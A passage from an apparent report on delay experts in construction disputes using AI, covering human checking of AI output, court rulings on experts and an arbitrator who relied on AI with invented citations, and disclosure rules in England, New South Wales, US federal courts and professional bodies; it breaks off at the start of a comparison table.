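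Links to sources are promising, but the law students' trial does not prove that they work. The students had either an assistant with links or no assistant, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the links. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking is easy with a link to the conditional approval letter, where the reader can see the condition, but not with a persuasive paragraph about why approval came on day 30. Neither would reveal a letter that the tool had left out.

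### Warnings, planted errors and second reviewers

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes seems to do little by itself to help them catch those mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI analyses of marketing data. The researchers repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some, but they still missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot. Setting out the AI's steps clearly, with alternatives for each decision, helped somewhat.

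Giving people more instructions can make their checking worse. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants checked a language model's answers to difficult questions, and some participants had AI-written guidelines on what to research. The guidelines didn't help overall, and participants who had them did worse in the first round. The researchers suggest that the extra questions in the guidelines may have divided participants' attention.

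None of these experiments tested planted errors as a remedy. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding known-innocent faces to lists of candidates, because anyone who picks one has clearly made a mistake. A consultancy could similarly plant wrong dates in a chronology. If it planted 20 and the reviewer found six of them, along with 12 real errors, the catch rate for planted errors would be 30 per cent. That would imply about 40 real errors, with 28 still undetected. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. Someone must also remove every planted error before the expert uses the chronology.

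None of the experiments measured how much a second human reviewer adds. If two people each catch a third of the errors independently, together they catch 56 per cent. They will probably do worse if the second knows that the first has approved the work, so Stewart and Kukucka recommend not telling the second reviewer what the first decided. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the managers in Wiles's experiment who caught fewer errors were also more likely to ask someone else to check the work. If the second person is equally relaxed because a manager has already looked, both may approve the work without opening the letter.

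Language models are poor at catching omissions when used as a second reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of asking a model to check AI-written clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Given a faulty note and a correct one, the model ranked them correctly 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the fault was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when content was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Two redesigned methods flagged 25 and 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3 and 6 per cent of correct notes.

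People may catch omissions about as often as other errors, as Biro's physicians did, but *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard for people to spot.

### How far this applies to delay experts

None of these experiments tested delay experts, who have more time than most of the participants had. That should help, since the fingerprint examiners made more errors in quick comparisons. But people don't always use extra time, and few participants in the second round of *Confirmation bias* spent more than 20 minutes on their research, although they could. Delay experts may also have little time for each document. Even with 200 hours, an analyst reviewing 40,000 documents has 18 seconds for each, far less than the law students had.

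The opposing expert is a second reviewer with good reason to look for mistakes, but mainly for those that hurt their own client. Suppose the contractor's expert misreads the approval date as day 30, which makes the contractor appear responsible for the delay. The employer's expert has a duty to the tribunal to correct the mistake if they notice it, but little incentive to look for it.

Signing the report should also make experts more careful. Wiles told HCAMag that people who draft an email with ChatGPT will probably read it before sending it, because their name is at the bottom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. But the expert who signs may not be the person who checked the dates, and a human assistant who checks them may expect the expert to catch any mistakes the assistant misses.

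People who are formally responsible for checking work may not check it carefully when time is short. Staff attorneys at the Los Angeles court in Worledge's study spend about four minutes on each debt case. The court granted all 92 requests for judgment in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to reject them. A delay expert is likely to do better on the few dates that decide the claim, because the other side will ask about them. Mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in the thousands of documents that the tool marked as irrelevant and that no one expects to discuss at the hearing.

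## What courts did when experts and an arbitrator relied on AI

Since 2024, judges in the United States, England and Canada have ruled on several experts, and one arbitrator, who relied on AI without checking it properly. None of these cases was a construction dispute, so they apply to delay claims only by analogy. The closest is *Matter of Weber*, in which the expert calculated a financial loss, as experts on quantum (the amount of money due) do in construction disputes.

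### Sources that did not exist

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025), opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) asked a federal court to block it. They noticed that the state's expert on AI and misinformation had cited an article that did not exist. *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* (Mosby, 2026) explains that his declaration cited two academic articles that AI had invented, and that the court excluded his evidence. *Experts would be wise to heed a recent warning to lawyers* (Bond Solon, 2025) quotes Judge Laura Provinzino's remark that this happened "in a case that revolves around the dangers of AI, no less". The judge still refused to block the law, for other reasons.

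The state lost all of his evidence, including whatever was sound in it, because of two citations. Mosby advises experts not to assume that knowing their subject will let them spot AI errors "by eye". An invented article tends to have the kind of title and authors that a specialist would expect. A delay expert could just as easily accept an invented letter in which the engineer promises to approve the drawings by Friday, because engineers do write such letters.

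The consequences were worse in *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, a case in the federal court in Tacoma. *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, describes three orders from 2026. In January the court excluded one group of experts on procedural grounds and noted invented citations in at least one of their reports. In July it sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings. The lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools, which she said she did not understand how to use. The experts had apparently not checked the citations.

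In August the court excluded another of the plaintiff's experts because the invented citations in his report made his opinions unreliable. Without him the plaintiff had too little evidence to go to trial, and the court dismissed the claims permanently.

That expert lost his credibility over citations that someone else may have put in his report. The Law Society Gazette reported that Mr Justice Waksman condemned conduct similar to the lawyer's, in which a solicitor insisted on supplying an AI-written draft. An expert therefore has to check a lawyer's text as carefully as a chatbot's, because a chatbot may have written it without the expert knowing.

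NWSidebar points out that most rulings on invented citations have so far penalized lawyers, whereas a party that loses its expert may be unable to prove its case. A contractor claiming an extension of time faces the same risk. In the sample project, a contractor without a delay expert would struggle to show that the engineer's late approval governed the completion date, and could owe the full $200,000.

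### Calculations the witness could not explain

*Matter of Weber* (2024), decided by the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, resembles a delay claim because it depended on what would have happened if someone had acted sooner. A trustee sold a property in the Bahamas for $485,000 in January 2022. Her nephew, who benefited from the trust, argued that she should have sold it years earlier. His expert assumed a sale at the end of 2004 that left $250,000 to invest, and estimated what the money would have earned in an index fund.

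At the hearing, the expert testified that he had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. He could not recall what he had asked it, and he could not say which sources it had used or how it arrived at an answer.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then used three court computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the same fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, and the first differed from the expert's figure. He accepted that the variations were not large, but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

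A spread of about 0.3 per cent would rarely change who wins. But the question has one right answer, and anyone can calculate it in a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns and get the same figure every time. The judge also tested only whether the three answers were consistent. He did not compare them with the fund's actual return, so all of them could have been wrong by much more than 0.3 per cent.

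The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. Its answers included advice to check with experts, which he took as a sign that its developers knew it needed supervision. This part of the opinion is weak, because a model's description of its own reliability is predicted text like the rest of its output. The better reason for rejecting the cross-check was that the witness could not explain it.

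The judge decided the case on grounds other than the expert's use of Copilot. He had already found that the trustee had not breached her duties, so there was no loss to calculate, and he had found the expert unreliable for other reasons. The expert's calculation began from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property. He estimated sale costs at $20,000, but the actual sale cost $38,070, and his supplemental report left out the $485,000 that the trust received. He also skipped the analysis he called the industry standard because it was too expensive.

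A wrong start date is a more familiar danger to delay analysts. A cross-check that uses the same inputs will confirm the arithmetic but won't reveal that the date is wrong.

Judge Schopf also ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the court should first hold a hearing on whether specialists in the field generally accept the method. General acceptance is New York's usual test for scientific evidence. The expert had insisted that his profession accepted Copilot for drafting reports, but could not name a publication to support this. By contrast, New York's highest court had allowed AI-assisted DNA analysis in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), after a hearing at which experts explained the software's formulas and its published validation.

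In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks the special rule was unnecessary because experts already have to explain their methods. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and an expert who uses a chatbot should hand over the questions for the same reason. A comment from the accountancy organisation AICPA & CIMA compares AI output with work by the expert's staff, which the expert must verify and understand well enough to explain at trial.

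Goldman's approach would suit delay experts, who are used to exchanging schedule files. But a chatbot, unlike a spreadsheet, can give different answers to the same question, so the expert needs to keep the answers as well as the questions, and to do the final calculation in software that follows fixed rules.

Using a chatbot as a cross-check does not always count against an expert witness. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes a product liability case in which a federal court in New York allowed evidence from an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm an opinion. The law firm contrasts this with cases in which lawyers and experts gave up "their independent judgment" for ready-made answers. The distinction makes sense if the opinion is sound without the chatbot. In *Weber*, the expert's opinion was unsound with or without Copilot.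 Even when an opinion is sound, the chatbot's agreement adds very little.

### A conclusion set in advance

In 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes, according to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Homeowners sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer from Knighthawk Engineering for its defence, whose report cost $90,000, according to Irish Legal News' *US*.

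One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like AI output. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), the engineer's deposition (questioning under oath before trial) stopped for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT logs, which filled 350 pages.

The engineer had asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault" and explain how his background suited him to give the opinion. In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" According to Irish Legal News, large parts of the report were identical to ChatGPT's first version. The engineer admitted that ChatGPT had created most of it but maintained that he was qualified to give the evidence.

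3M tried to disqualify its own expert. The plaintiffs then called him as a witness themselves, which is unusual. The jury awarded $61 million and found that 3M was 30 per cent liable.

The reports do not establish that the prompts caused the verdict. The plaintiffs had other evidence. The federal Chemical Safety Board had traced the explosion to leaking propylene, and a failure in the gas detection system had contributed to it. 3M might have lost even with a flawless expert. The jury also placed 70 per cent of the liability elsewhere, so it did not take the discredited report as proof that 3M was solely to blame. 3M did clearly lose the use of its expert, who became a witness for the other side.

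Some of the log may also look worse than it was, since an engineer might upload a picture to test how well ChatGPT recognises the equipment. The request to show "0% at fault" is much harder to defend, because it fixed the conclusion before the analysis. Experts favoured their own clients before AI, as the delay experts in *Costain v Haswell* did, but a chat log can record the intention in the expert's own words.

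404 Media presents the case as evidence that a party can obtain an expert's prompts through discovery, the American process in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. Will Moye, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, warned other lawyers that their opponents can subpoena prompts. Disclosure is often narrower in arbitration and in other countries, so the other side would not always see a delay expert's log, but the expert cannot know in advance whether they will.

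An expert who deletes the log may be unable to say what he asked, like the witness in *Weber*, and may also have to explain the deletion. It is safer to write every prompt on the assumption that opposing counsel will read it aloud.

In the sample project, a contractor's expert could ask a model to "show that the engineer caused all ten days of delay". The expert could instead ask for every document relevant to the approval date, including any that suggest the contractor was responsible. The second request would be easier to defend in cross-examination. It is also more likely to turn up the engineer's rejection letter of day 8, if that letter is in the file.

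### Professional judgement handed over

*Cornwall County Council v M* [2026] EWFC 306 was a family case about the future care of three children, after a finding of extensive physical abuse by their parents of two of them and an older sibling. An independent social worker, acting as an expert, wrote five assessments of the parents and of relatives who might look after the children. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) explains how her use of Copilot came to light.

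She did not mention AI in the first assessment. In the second, replying to questions, she said she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She added that she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Later reports nevertheless contained comments on the drafting that she appears to have pasted from Copilot by mistake. One comment was that the new version was about half the length and "more likely to withstand cross-examination".

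According to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), the judge had no significant objection to using Copilot to transcribe conversations or improve spelling and grammar. But he found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report, and he could not give her evidence considerable weight.

This result was milder than exclusion but still serious. The Transparency Project notes that an independent assessment costs time and money, and that its conclusions usually carry more weight than those of the other social workers in the case. The judge raised no problems with the reports from the council, the children's guardian and a psychologist, so he had other evidence. A tribunal in a delay dispute, by contrast, may have only two delay experts, one for each side. If it gives little weight to one, it may be left with only the other's figure.

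The stray comments prove that nobody read the final reports carefully, but not that Copilot formed the opinion about the parents. She may have reached her conclusions before asking it to shorten the text. Editing can still change an opinion. A delay expert might write that late approval "contributed to" ten days of delay, then ask a model only for clearer prose. If the model shortens the phrase to "caused", the finding no longer allows for the contractor's steelwork as another cause.

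The Transparency Project cites research by the legal charity JUSTICE on an AI tool that records and transcribes social workers' meetings. The audio is not available later, the tool tends to fill in gaps, and a social worker giving evidence months afterwards may not recognise the written version. AI-written minutes of a site meeting could have the same problems, and a delay analyst would be treating them as a source record.

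### An award based on five authorities that did not exist

An arbitrator can make the same mistakes as an expert, and the losing party has fewer ways to correct them. In Quebec, a court cannot set aside an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. That rule was the main obstacle for the claimants in the Superior Court of Quebec case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026).

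Osman, which ran a care home, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. Its agreement allowed 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The health body confirmed its refusal to pay on 3 November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, sent the notice on 1 August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025 because the notice was late. Construction contracts often contain similar deadlines, and a contractor that gives late notice of a delay can lose its right to more time.

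Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was contrary to public policy because Quebec's Civil Code does not let parties set their own limitation period (the time allowed for starting a legal action). The period for a breach of contract is three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument. A court asks whether the outcome of an award is incompatible with public policy, and an error in interpreting the law is not enough. In any case, the 90 days were a deadline for giving notice, not a limitation period. He relied on a 2012 construction case in which the Court of Appeal enforced a clause giving a contractor 120 days to notify the owner of a claim.

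The second argument succeeded. The claimants said that the arbitrator had handed part of his decision to AI and so had not followed the agreed procedure. Five authorities supported the award's legal reasoning, and all the others appeared only in summaries of what the parties had argued. The judge went through the five:

| Authority in the award | What the arbitrator used it for | What the court found |
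|---|---|---|
| Article by Frédéric Bachand, 2016 | Limitation periods differ from contractual deadlines | Nobody could find it |
| *City of Montreal v. Syndicat des cols bleus*, 2005 | Clear and reasonable deadlines are valid | Reference belongs to another decision |
| *Groleau v. Yellow Pages*, 2011 | Courts must respect negotiated deadlines | Reference belongs to another decision |
| *Tremblay v. Commission scolaire de la Jonquière*, 2002 | A deadline in a collective agreement is valid | Reference belongs to another decision |
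| *CHU Ste-Justine* arbitration, 2018 | A tribunal accepted a 30-day contractual limit | Quebec's legal information service confirmed that it does not exist |

The health body objected that no expert had proved the use of AI. Justice Sheehan replied that the claimants only had to show that AI had more likely than not been used. He concluded from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up control of the result.

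He said this mattered because the parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten people and were entitled to that person's decision. He added that an arbitrator has to keep the deliberations secret, and that writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge or arbitrator sometimes discovers only while writing that a first impression was wrong. Assistants may still help with research, translation or citations, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting.

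The most debatable part of the judgment is the inference from false citations that the arbitrator delegated the decision to AI. Justice Sheehan does not refer to any prompts, logs or explanation from the arbitrator. An arbitrator could reach a decision alone and then ask a chatbot for cases to support it, which would be careless but would not be delegation. Justice Sheehan would probably answer that the difference hardly matters when every authority is false. He wrote that a party could reasonably believe that checking the authorities properly would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

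It is uncertain whether a careful arbitrator would have reached a different result. The judge cited a real decision that supports the same outcome as the award, so a careful arbitrator might also have dismissed the claim. But the court heard that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

On 22 April 2026 he set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. More than eight months after the award, Osman could argue again about whether its notice was late, but it had not won the money it claimed.

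Justice Sheehan added that not every award with wrong references or AI-assisted drafting should be treated the same way. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award, and minimal use of AI, or use on a minor issue, could lead to a different result. He also distinguished earlier federal cases about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays information to immigration officers, because the officers in those cases had made the decisions themselves.

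By that reasoning, an arbitrator in a delay dispute could probably use a model to tidy up the project history, but not to choose between the two experts' critical paths. The judgment would be much less help to a party harmed by an expert's AI error. If the arbitrator honestly relied on a report that wrongly gave day 30 as the approval date, the result would be a wrong finding of fact that the court could not reopen, so someone has to catch the error before the award.

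The Quebec and Cornwall judges also described the risk to confidential information differently. Justice Sheehan warned that what users enter into an AI tool becomes part of its database and may reach other users. The judge in *Cornwall* called Copilot a closed, secure tool with no risk of publication. Neither description fits every product, so an expert has to check the tool's terms and settings before uploading a client's records.

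### What case reports leave out

These reports are good evidence of what judges do when they discover a failure, but not of how often failures happen. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 British cases by October 2026, some confirmed and some only suspected. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many documents people prepared with AI and how many false citations nobody noticed.

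Both unknowns greatly affect the estimated share of documents with false citations. Suppose that lawyers and experts prepared 100,000 court documents with AI. If readers noticed half of the documents with false citations, the 100 cases would imply 200 such documents, or 0.2 per cent of the total. If they noticed one in twenty, there would be 2,000, or 2 per cent. With only 10,000 documents in total, the same assumptions would give 2 and 20 per cent.

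A rising count is also hard to interpret. In the Bond Solon survey, the share of experts using AI roughly doubled in a year. That alone could double the number of cases, even if experts checked their work as carefully as before. Opponents have also learned to look for invented citations, which would raise the count even if AI use stayed the same.

The reported cases probably also over-represent AI errors that are easy to spot. Anyone could look up the missing articles in *Kohls* and the case references in *ARIHQ*, and anyone reading the social worker's reports could see Copilot's comments. A date misread from a real letter is much harder to notice. Invented sources are therefore likely to be over-represented, while misreadings and omissions, which can do more harm in a delay analysis, are likely to be missing.

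Many construction disputes also stay out of public view because parties settle them or take them to arbitration, where awards are often confidential. The award in *ARIHQ* received public attention because the losing side went to court. Even in open court, a judge may reject a delay analysis without anyone asking whether AI helped to produce it.

Successful uses are even harder to find. If an expert's AI-assisted chronology is correct, the other side has nothing to complain about, so no ruling mentions it. A tribunal therefore cannot tell from the reported cases whether evidence prepared with AI is less reliable than evidence prepared without it. The judges in *City Inn* and *Skanska* lost confidence in delay experts who had not used a chatbot.

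## What rules and professional bodies require of experts who use AI

In most of the reported cases, an expert's use of AI became known because an opponent looked up a citation or a stray comment was left in the final report. Courts and professional bodies are deciding whether experts should have to disclose that use. As of December 2026, New South Wales has binding rules on AI in expert reports, England and Wales has only a recommendation, and the US federal courts rely on the rule that already governs all expert evidence. Professional bodies have added standards and guidance, which bind only some delay experts.

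### The proposed declaration in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure but cannot change the rules. Its working group on AI published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, in February 2026. The group's original task did not include experts' own use of AI, but the group asked to add it.

In February the group proposed that experts explain in their reports how they had used AI and name the tools. The proposal would have added this requirement to the provision on the statement of truth that experts already sign. The only exemption was for "administrative uses", such as correcting spelling, transcribing speech and formatting.

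The Civil Justice Council's final report came out at the end of October. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, one of its 15 recommendations is that experts should make a declaration if AI has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their report. Legal Futures adds that the group was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself. The declaration would need enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence.

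The change in wording could matter in a delay case. Suppose an expert asks a language model to find the letter approving the switchgear drawings, then reads the letter and takes the date from it. The February proposal would require the expert to explain that search because it was not administrative. Under the October test, the expert could argue that the date came from the letter and the model did not influence it. The other side could reply that the model's output determined which letter the expert read.

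The group had mixed views on such searches from the start. In its interim report, it wrote that it was "difficult to see why" experts should necessarily disclose that they had used AI to extract material from large numbers of documents, but the proposal that followed did not exempt this use.

The group also changed its approach to naming the tool. In February it worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, whom the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* lists as the group's deputy chair, now expects experts to describe their method and confirm that AI was appropriate for it. According to So, she expects them to name the tool only "exceptionally".

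That worry is a poor reason for a delay expert not to name the model. In Zouaghi's scheduling test, the best model scored 0.95 out of 1 and several others scored below 0.25. An opponent who knows only that "a language model" checked the critical path cannot tell whether the expert used a strong model or a weak one.

### What lawyers would not have to declare

The final report does not recommend a general declaration for statements of case (which set out each side's claim or defence), skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents. Lawyers would remain responsible for them under their existing professional duties. The group also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name their AI tools.

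The interim report counted chronologies among these advocacy documents. A solicitor could therefore use AI to write a chronology that puts the approval on day 30 and send it to the delay expert without declaring the use of AI. If the expert relied on it, AI would have influenced the expert's report without the expert knowing. To make an accurate declaration, the expert would have to ask how the solicitor prepared the chronology.

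The rules leave a larger gap at disclosure, when the parties hand over documents to each other. The Civil Justice Council noted in February that people test an AI search at the start but may play no part in the final selection of documents. It still saw no pressing need for parties to declare such searches, partly because it knew of no dispute about them that had needed a court to intervene. Under the final report, any guidance on this depends on a separate group reviewing the disclosure rules, according to Legal Futures. If a tool wrongly marks the engineer's rejection letter as irrelevant, the contractor's expert may never receive it, and a declaration about the expert's own software would not help.

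Under the proposals, experts may use AI-generated material as long as they explain it. The requirements are stricter for witnesses of fact, such as a site manager who explains why the crane stopped. These witnesses would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because the evidence should be in their own words.

None of this binds experts yet. The Council wants the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to draft a new practice direction. It also wants changes to the 2014 guidance on instructing experts.

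### A judge's advice to declare now

At Bond Solon's expert witness conference in November 2026, Mrs Justice Smith encouraged experts to start disclosing their use of AI immediately rather than wait for the new rules. According to So, she warned that those who did not might face searching questions in cross-examination. The disclosure she described was broad, covering tools that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" the evidence.

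Delay experts have good reason to follow this speech, although a speech does not create a duty. Smith is interim deputy head of the part of the High Court that includes the specialist construction court. An expert preparing a report now may also give evidence after the rules have changed.

She also advised experts to check at the start of the job whether they are allowed to use AI at all, because data protection, intellectual property or regulatory rules may prevent it. They should also tell their solicitors what they plan to use, even if the instructions do not mention AI. On a construction project, the solicitor may know of a confidentiality clause that prohibits uploading the drawings to an outside service.

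Smith considers the main risk to be "the erosion of independent judgment", with experts letting AI form their opinions. A declaration is a weak safeguard against this, because an expert could accurately state that a model compared the causes of delay and a person reviewed the comparison, even if the reviewer simply accepted it.

### How far "influenced" reaches

Lawyers have objected that the word "influenced" could cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. Their complaint is about witnesses' evidence, but the proposed test for experts uses the same word. An expert quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* had already asked for precision when the consultation opened.

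In delay work, the hardest cases are tools that affect what the expert reads without writing any of the report. For example, a classifier might mark 36,000 of 40,000 documents as irrelevant. It is also unclear which software counts as AI, and the working group asked in its consultation whether the term was clear enough to use in a rule.

One workable reading is that a tool counts if a mistake by it could have changed a finding or the evidence for it. The classifier would then count because it could hide the rejection letter, but a spelling checker would not. A model asked to improve the prose would count if it could change "contributed to" to "caused". This reading covers nearly every AI tool used on the project records, so it would be tolerable only if the declaration could be short.

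### Permission first in New South Wales

In New South Wales, experts need the court's permission before they use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it from the same day, and the Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2026) did so from 12 January 2026. The NSW Land and Environment Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* has the same rule, after a reminder that an expert report must state the expert's own opinion and reasoning.

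The legal publisher By Lawyers reports that these requirements also appear outside the practice notes, in amendments to the court rules and the code of conduct for expert witnesses. According to Practice Source's *Australia*, a lawyer who asks permission for an expert to use AI must state the expected benefits, and the expert must then explain in the report how they used it. Lawyers must also tell experts about these requirements when instructing them, so an expert from abroad should hear about them before starting work.

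*Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, published by Patmore's employer, Alvarez & Marsal, describes the New South Wales requirements as among the most cautious in the world. They apply only to generative AI. The definition excludes software that corrects spelling, transcribes, translates or formats text, as well as ordinary search engines and dedicated legal research tools. It probably also excludes a classifier that only labels letters, because the classifier generates no substantive content. It almost certainly includes a language model that drafts the chronology for a report. It is less clear whether it includes a model that extracts dates for a chronology the expert then writes, so the New South Wales requirements are also vague in scope.

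The note also limits which records an expert can put into an AI tool. According to Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice*, the limits apply to material produced on subpoena and other documents that a party may use only for the case. One condition is that nobody uses them to train an AI model. In a delay dispute, the limits could cover most of what the other side hands over, including its native schedule files.

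Chief Justice Andrew Bell announced a review of the note in November 2025 and invited comments until 18 December, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025). The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed the note as current in May 2026.

### Existing duties in the US federal courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already applies to a delay expert who uses AI. The party calling the expert must show that the opinion would help the court, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule does not require a separate statement about AI.

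Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. For example, a contractor's project manager might give the court a chatbot's analysis of who caused the delay without knowing how the chatbot reached it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 does not clearly cover such evidence. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees the same gap but thinks the existing rules already deal adequately with experts, according to an abstract posted by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*.

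The proposal has stalled. The committee published it for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to take it forward for the time being. The committee above it took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* was written for an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of May, any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

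Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 wanted to stop parties from avoiding the tests that human experts face, as the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others criticized the phrase "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it would include a computer printout.

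The committee's redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, but its definition is also wide, covering machine-based systems that make predictions for objectives set by people. Primavera P6 predicts a completion date from a schedule that people enter, so an opponent who read the definition literally could argue that it counts as AI. A project manager who offered a P6 forecast without an expert might then have to prove that the software was reliable.

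Rule 707 would change little for a delay expert who testifies, because Rule 702 would still apply. The notes to the redraft are more useful because they list questions a judge should ask about an AI system. One is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. A vendor's test on past disputes may not meet that standard, because some of the classifiers in Wei's study did much worse on a dispute outside their training data. The list also includes what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

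Some American judges require declarations of AI use, though mainly from lawyers, as in *Matter of Weber*. The Civil Justice Council cites a Pennsylvania magistrate judge's order that covers complaints, motions, briefs and other papers. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare such a document must disclose this, identify the passages concerned, name the tool, explain how it was used, and certify that every citation is accurate.

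### The three approaches in one dispute

Suppose the employer's expert has a language model read 2,000 scanned letters and draft a chronology. The model takes a date, day 30, from the conditional approval, nobody checks it, and the expert reports that the contractor caused the delay.

If the employer's expert declares the use of AI, the contractor's expert learns from the report that a model extracted the dates. With $200,000 at stake for the contractor, that is a good reason to check the dates against the approval letters. The declaration comes late, after the employer's expert has formed an opinion, but still before the hearing. It also takes little work if the employer's expert kept notes.

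If the expert needs permission, the contractor hears about the model before the work starts. The contractor's lawyers could then ask the judge to allow the model only if a person checks every date on the critical path. However, the judge has to decide before anyone knows how well the model reads these scans. The parties also pay for an application, which is hard to justify if the tool only drafts a list of dates.

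Under existing duties alone, the contractor has to find out by asking. That can work in an American case, as it did with 3M's expert, but it works less well in an arbitration with little disclosure. If nobody asks, the expert still has a duty to give a reliable opinion, but the other side has no particular reason to doubt the date.

Singapore's courts fall between the first and last of these. According to the Civil Justice Council, the courts do not require a statement in advance, but they may ask a court user to declare that any use of AI complied with their guidance. This avoids routine paperwork, but the court must first suspect that someone used AI.

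For reading and sorting records, a declaration seems the best of these options, though none of them requires anyone to read the original documents. Permission makes more sense for unusual uses that could decide the case, such as a model that estimates how many days of delay each party caused. A judge could then hear both experts on the method before either side has paid for a full analysis.

### Professional standards and guidance

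In arbitration, the parties and the arbitrators settle the procedure, and court rules do not normally apply. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators last updated its guideline on AI in September 2025. Under the guideline, arbitrators can direct the parties to disclose AI use that may affect the evidence or the outcome, including use by their experts, and using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility. The guideline also includes a model agreement and a model procedural order. It is not binding by itself, so a party that wants declarations about AI use from both delay experts should ask for an order before the experts start work.

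RICS has gone further by making its professional standard on the responsible use of AI mandatory for members and regulated firms from 9 March 2026. They must tell clients in writing, in advance, when they intend to use AI. If an AI output materially affects the service, a surveyor must also assess its reliability and record that judgement. A chartered surveyor acting as a delay expert must comply even in a private arbitration, whereas an opposing expert who is an engineer may have no equivalent duty.

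However, the surveyor's duty to inform is to the client. A surveyor could tell the contractor about the language model, keep a careful record of the checks and still say nothing to the tribunal. The standard therefore does not replace a declaration in the report, though the records it requires would make one easier to write.

The Academy of Experts distinguishes between independent and advisory experts. The English declaration would apply to the independent expert's report, but that report may draw on an advisory expert's work. If an advisory expert uses AI to build a chronology and the independent expert later adopts it, the independent expert needs to know where it came from.

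There is less guidance on the analysis itself. AACE International had no recommended practice for machine learning in 2024, and the Society of Construction Law's Protocol predates today's chatbots. A delay expert can describe what a tool did, but without an accepted standard for the work, it will be difficult to confirm that using the tool was appropriate, as the proposed English declaration would require.

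The main rules and proposals compare as follows:

| Body or rule | Status | Who is covered | What they must declare | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
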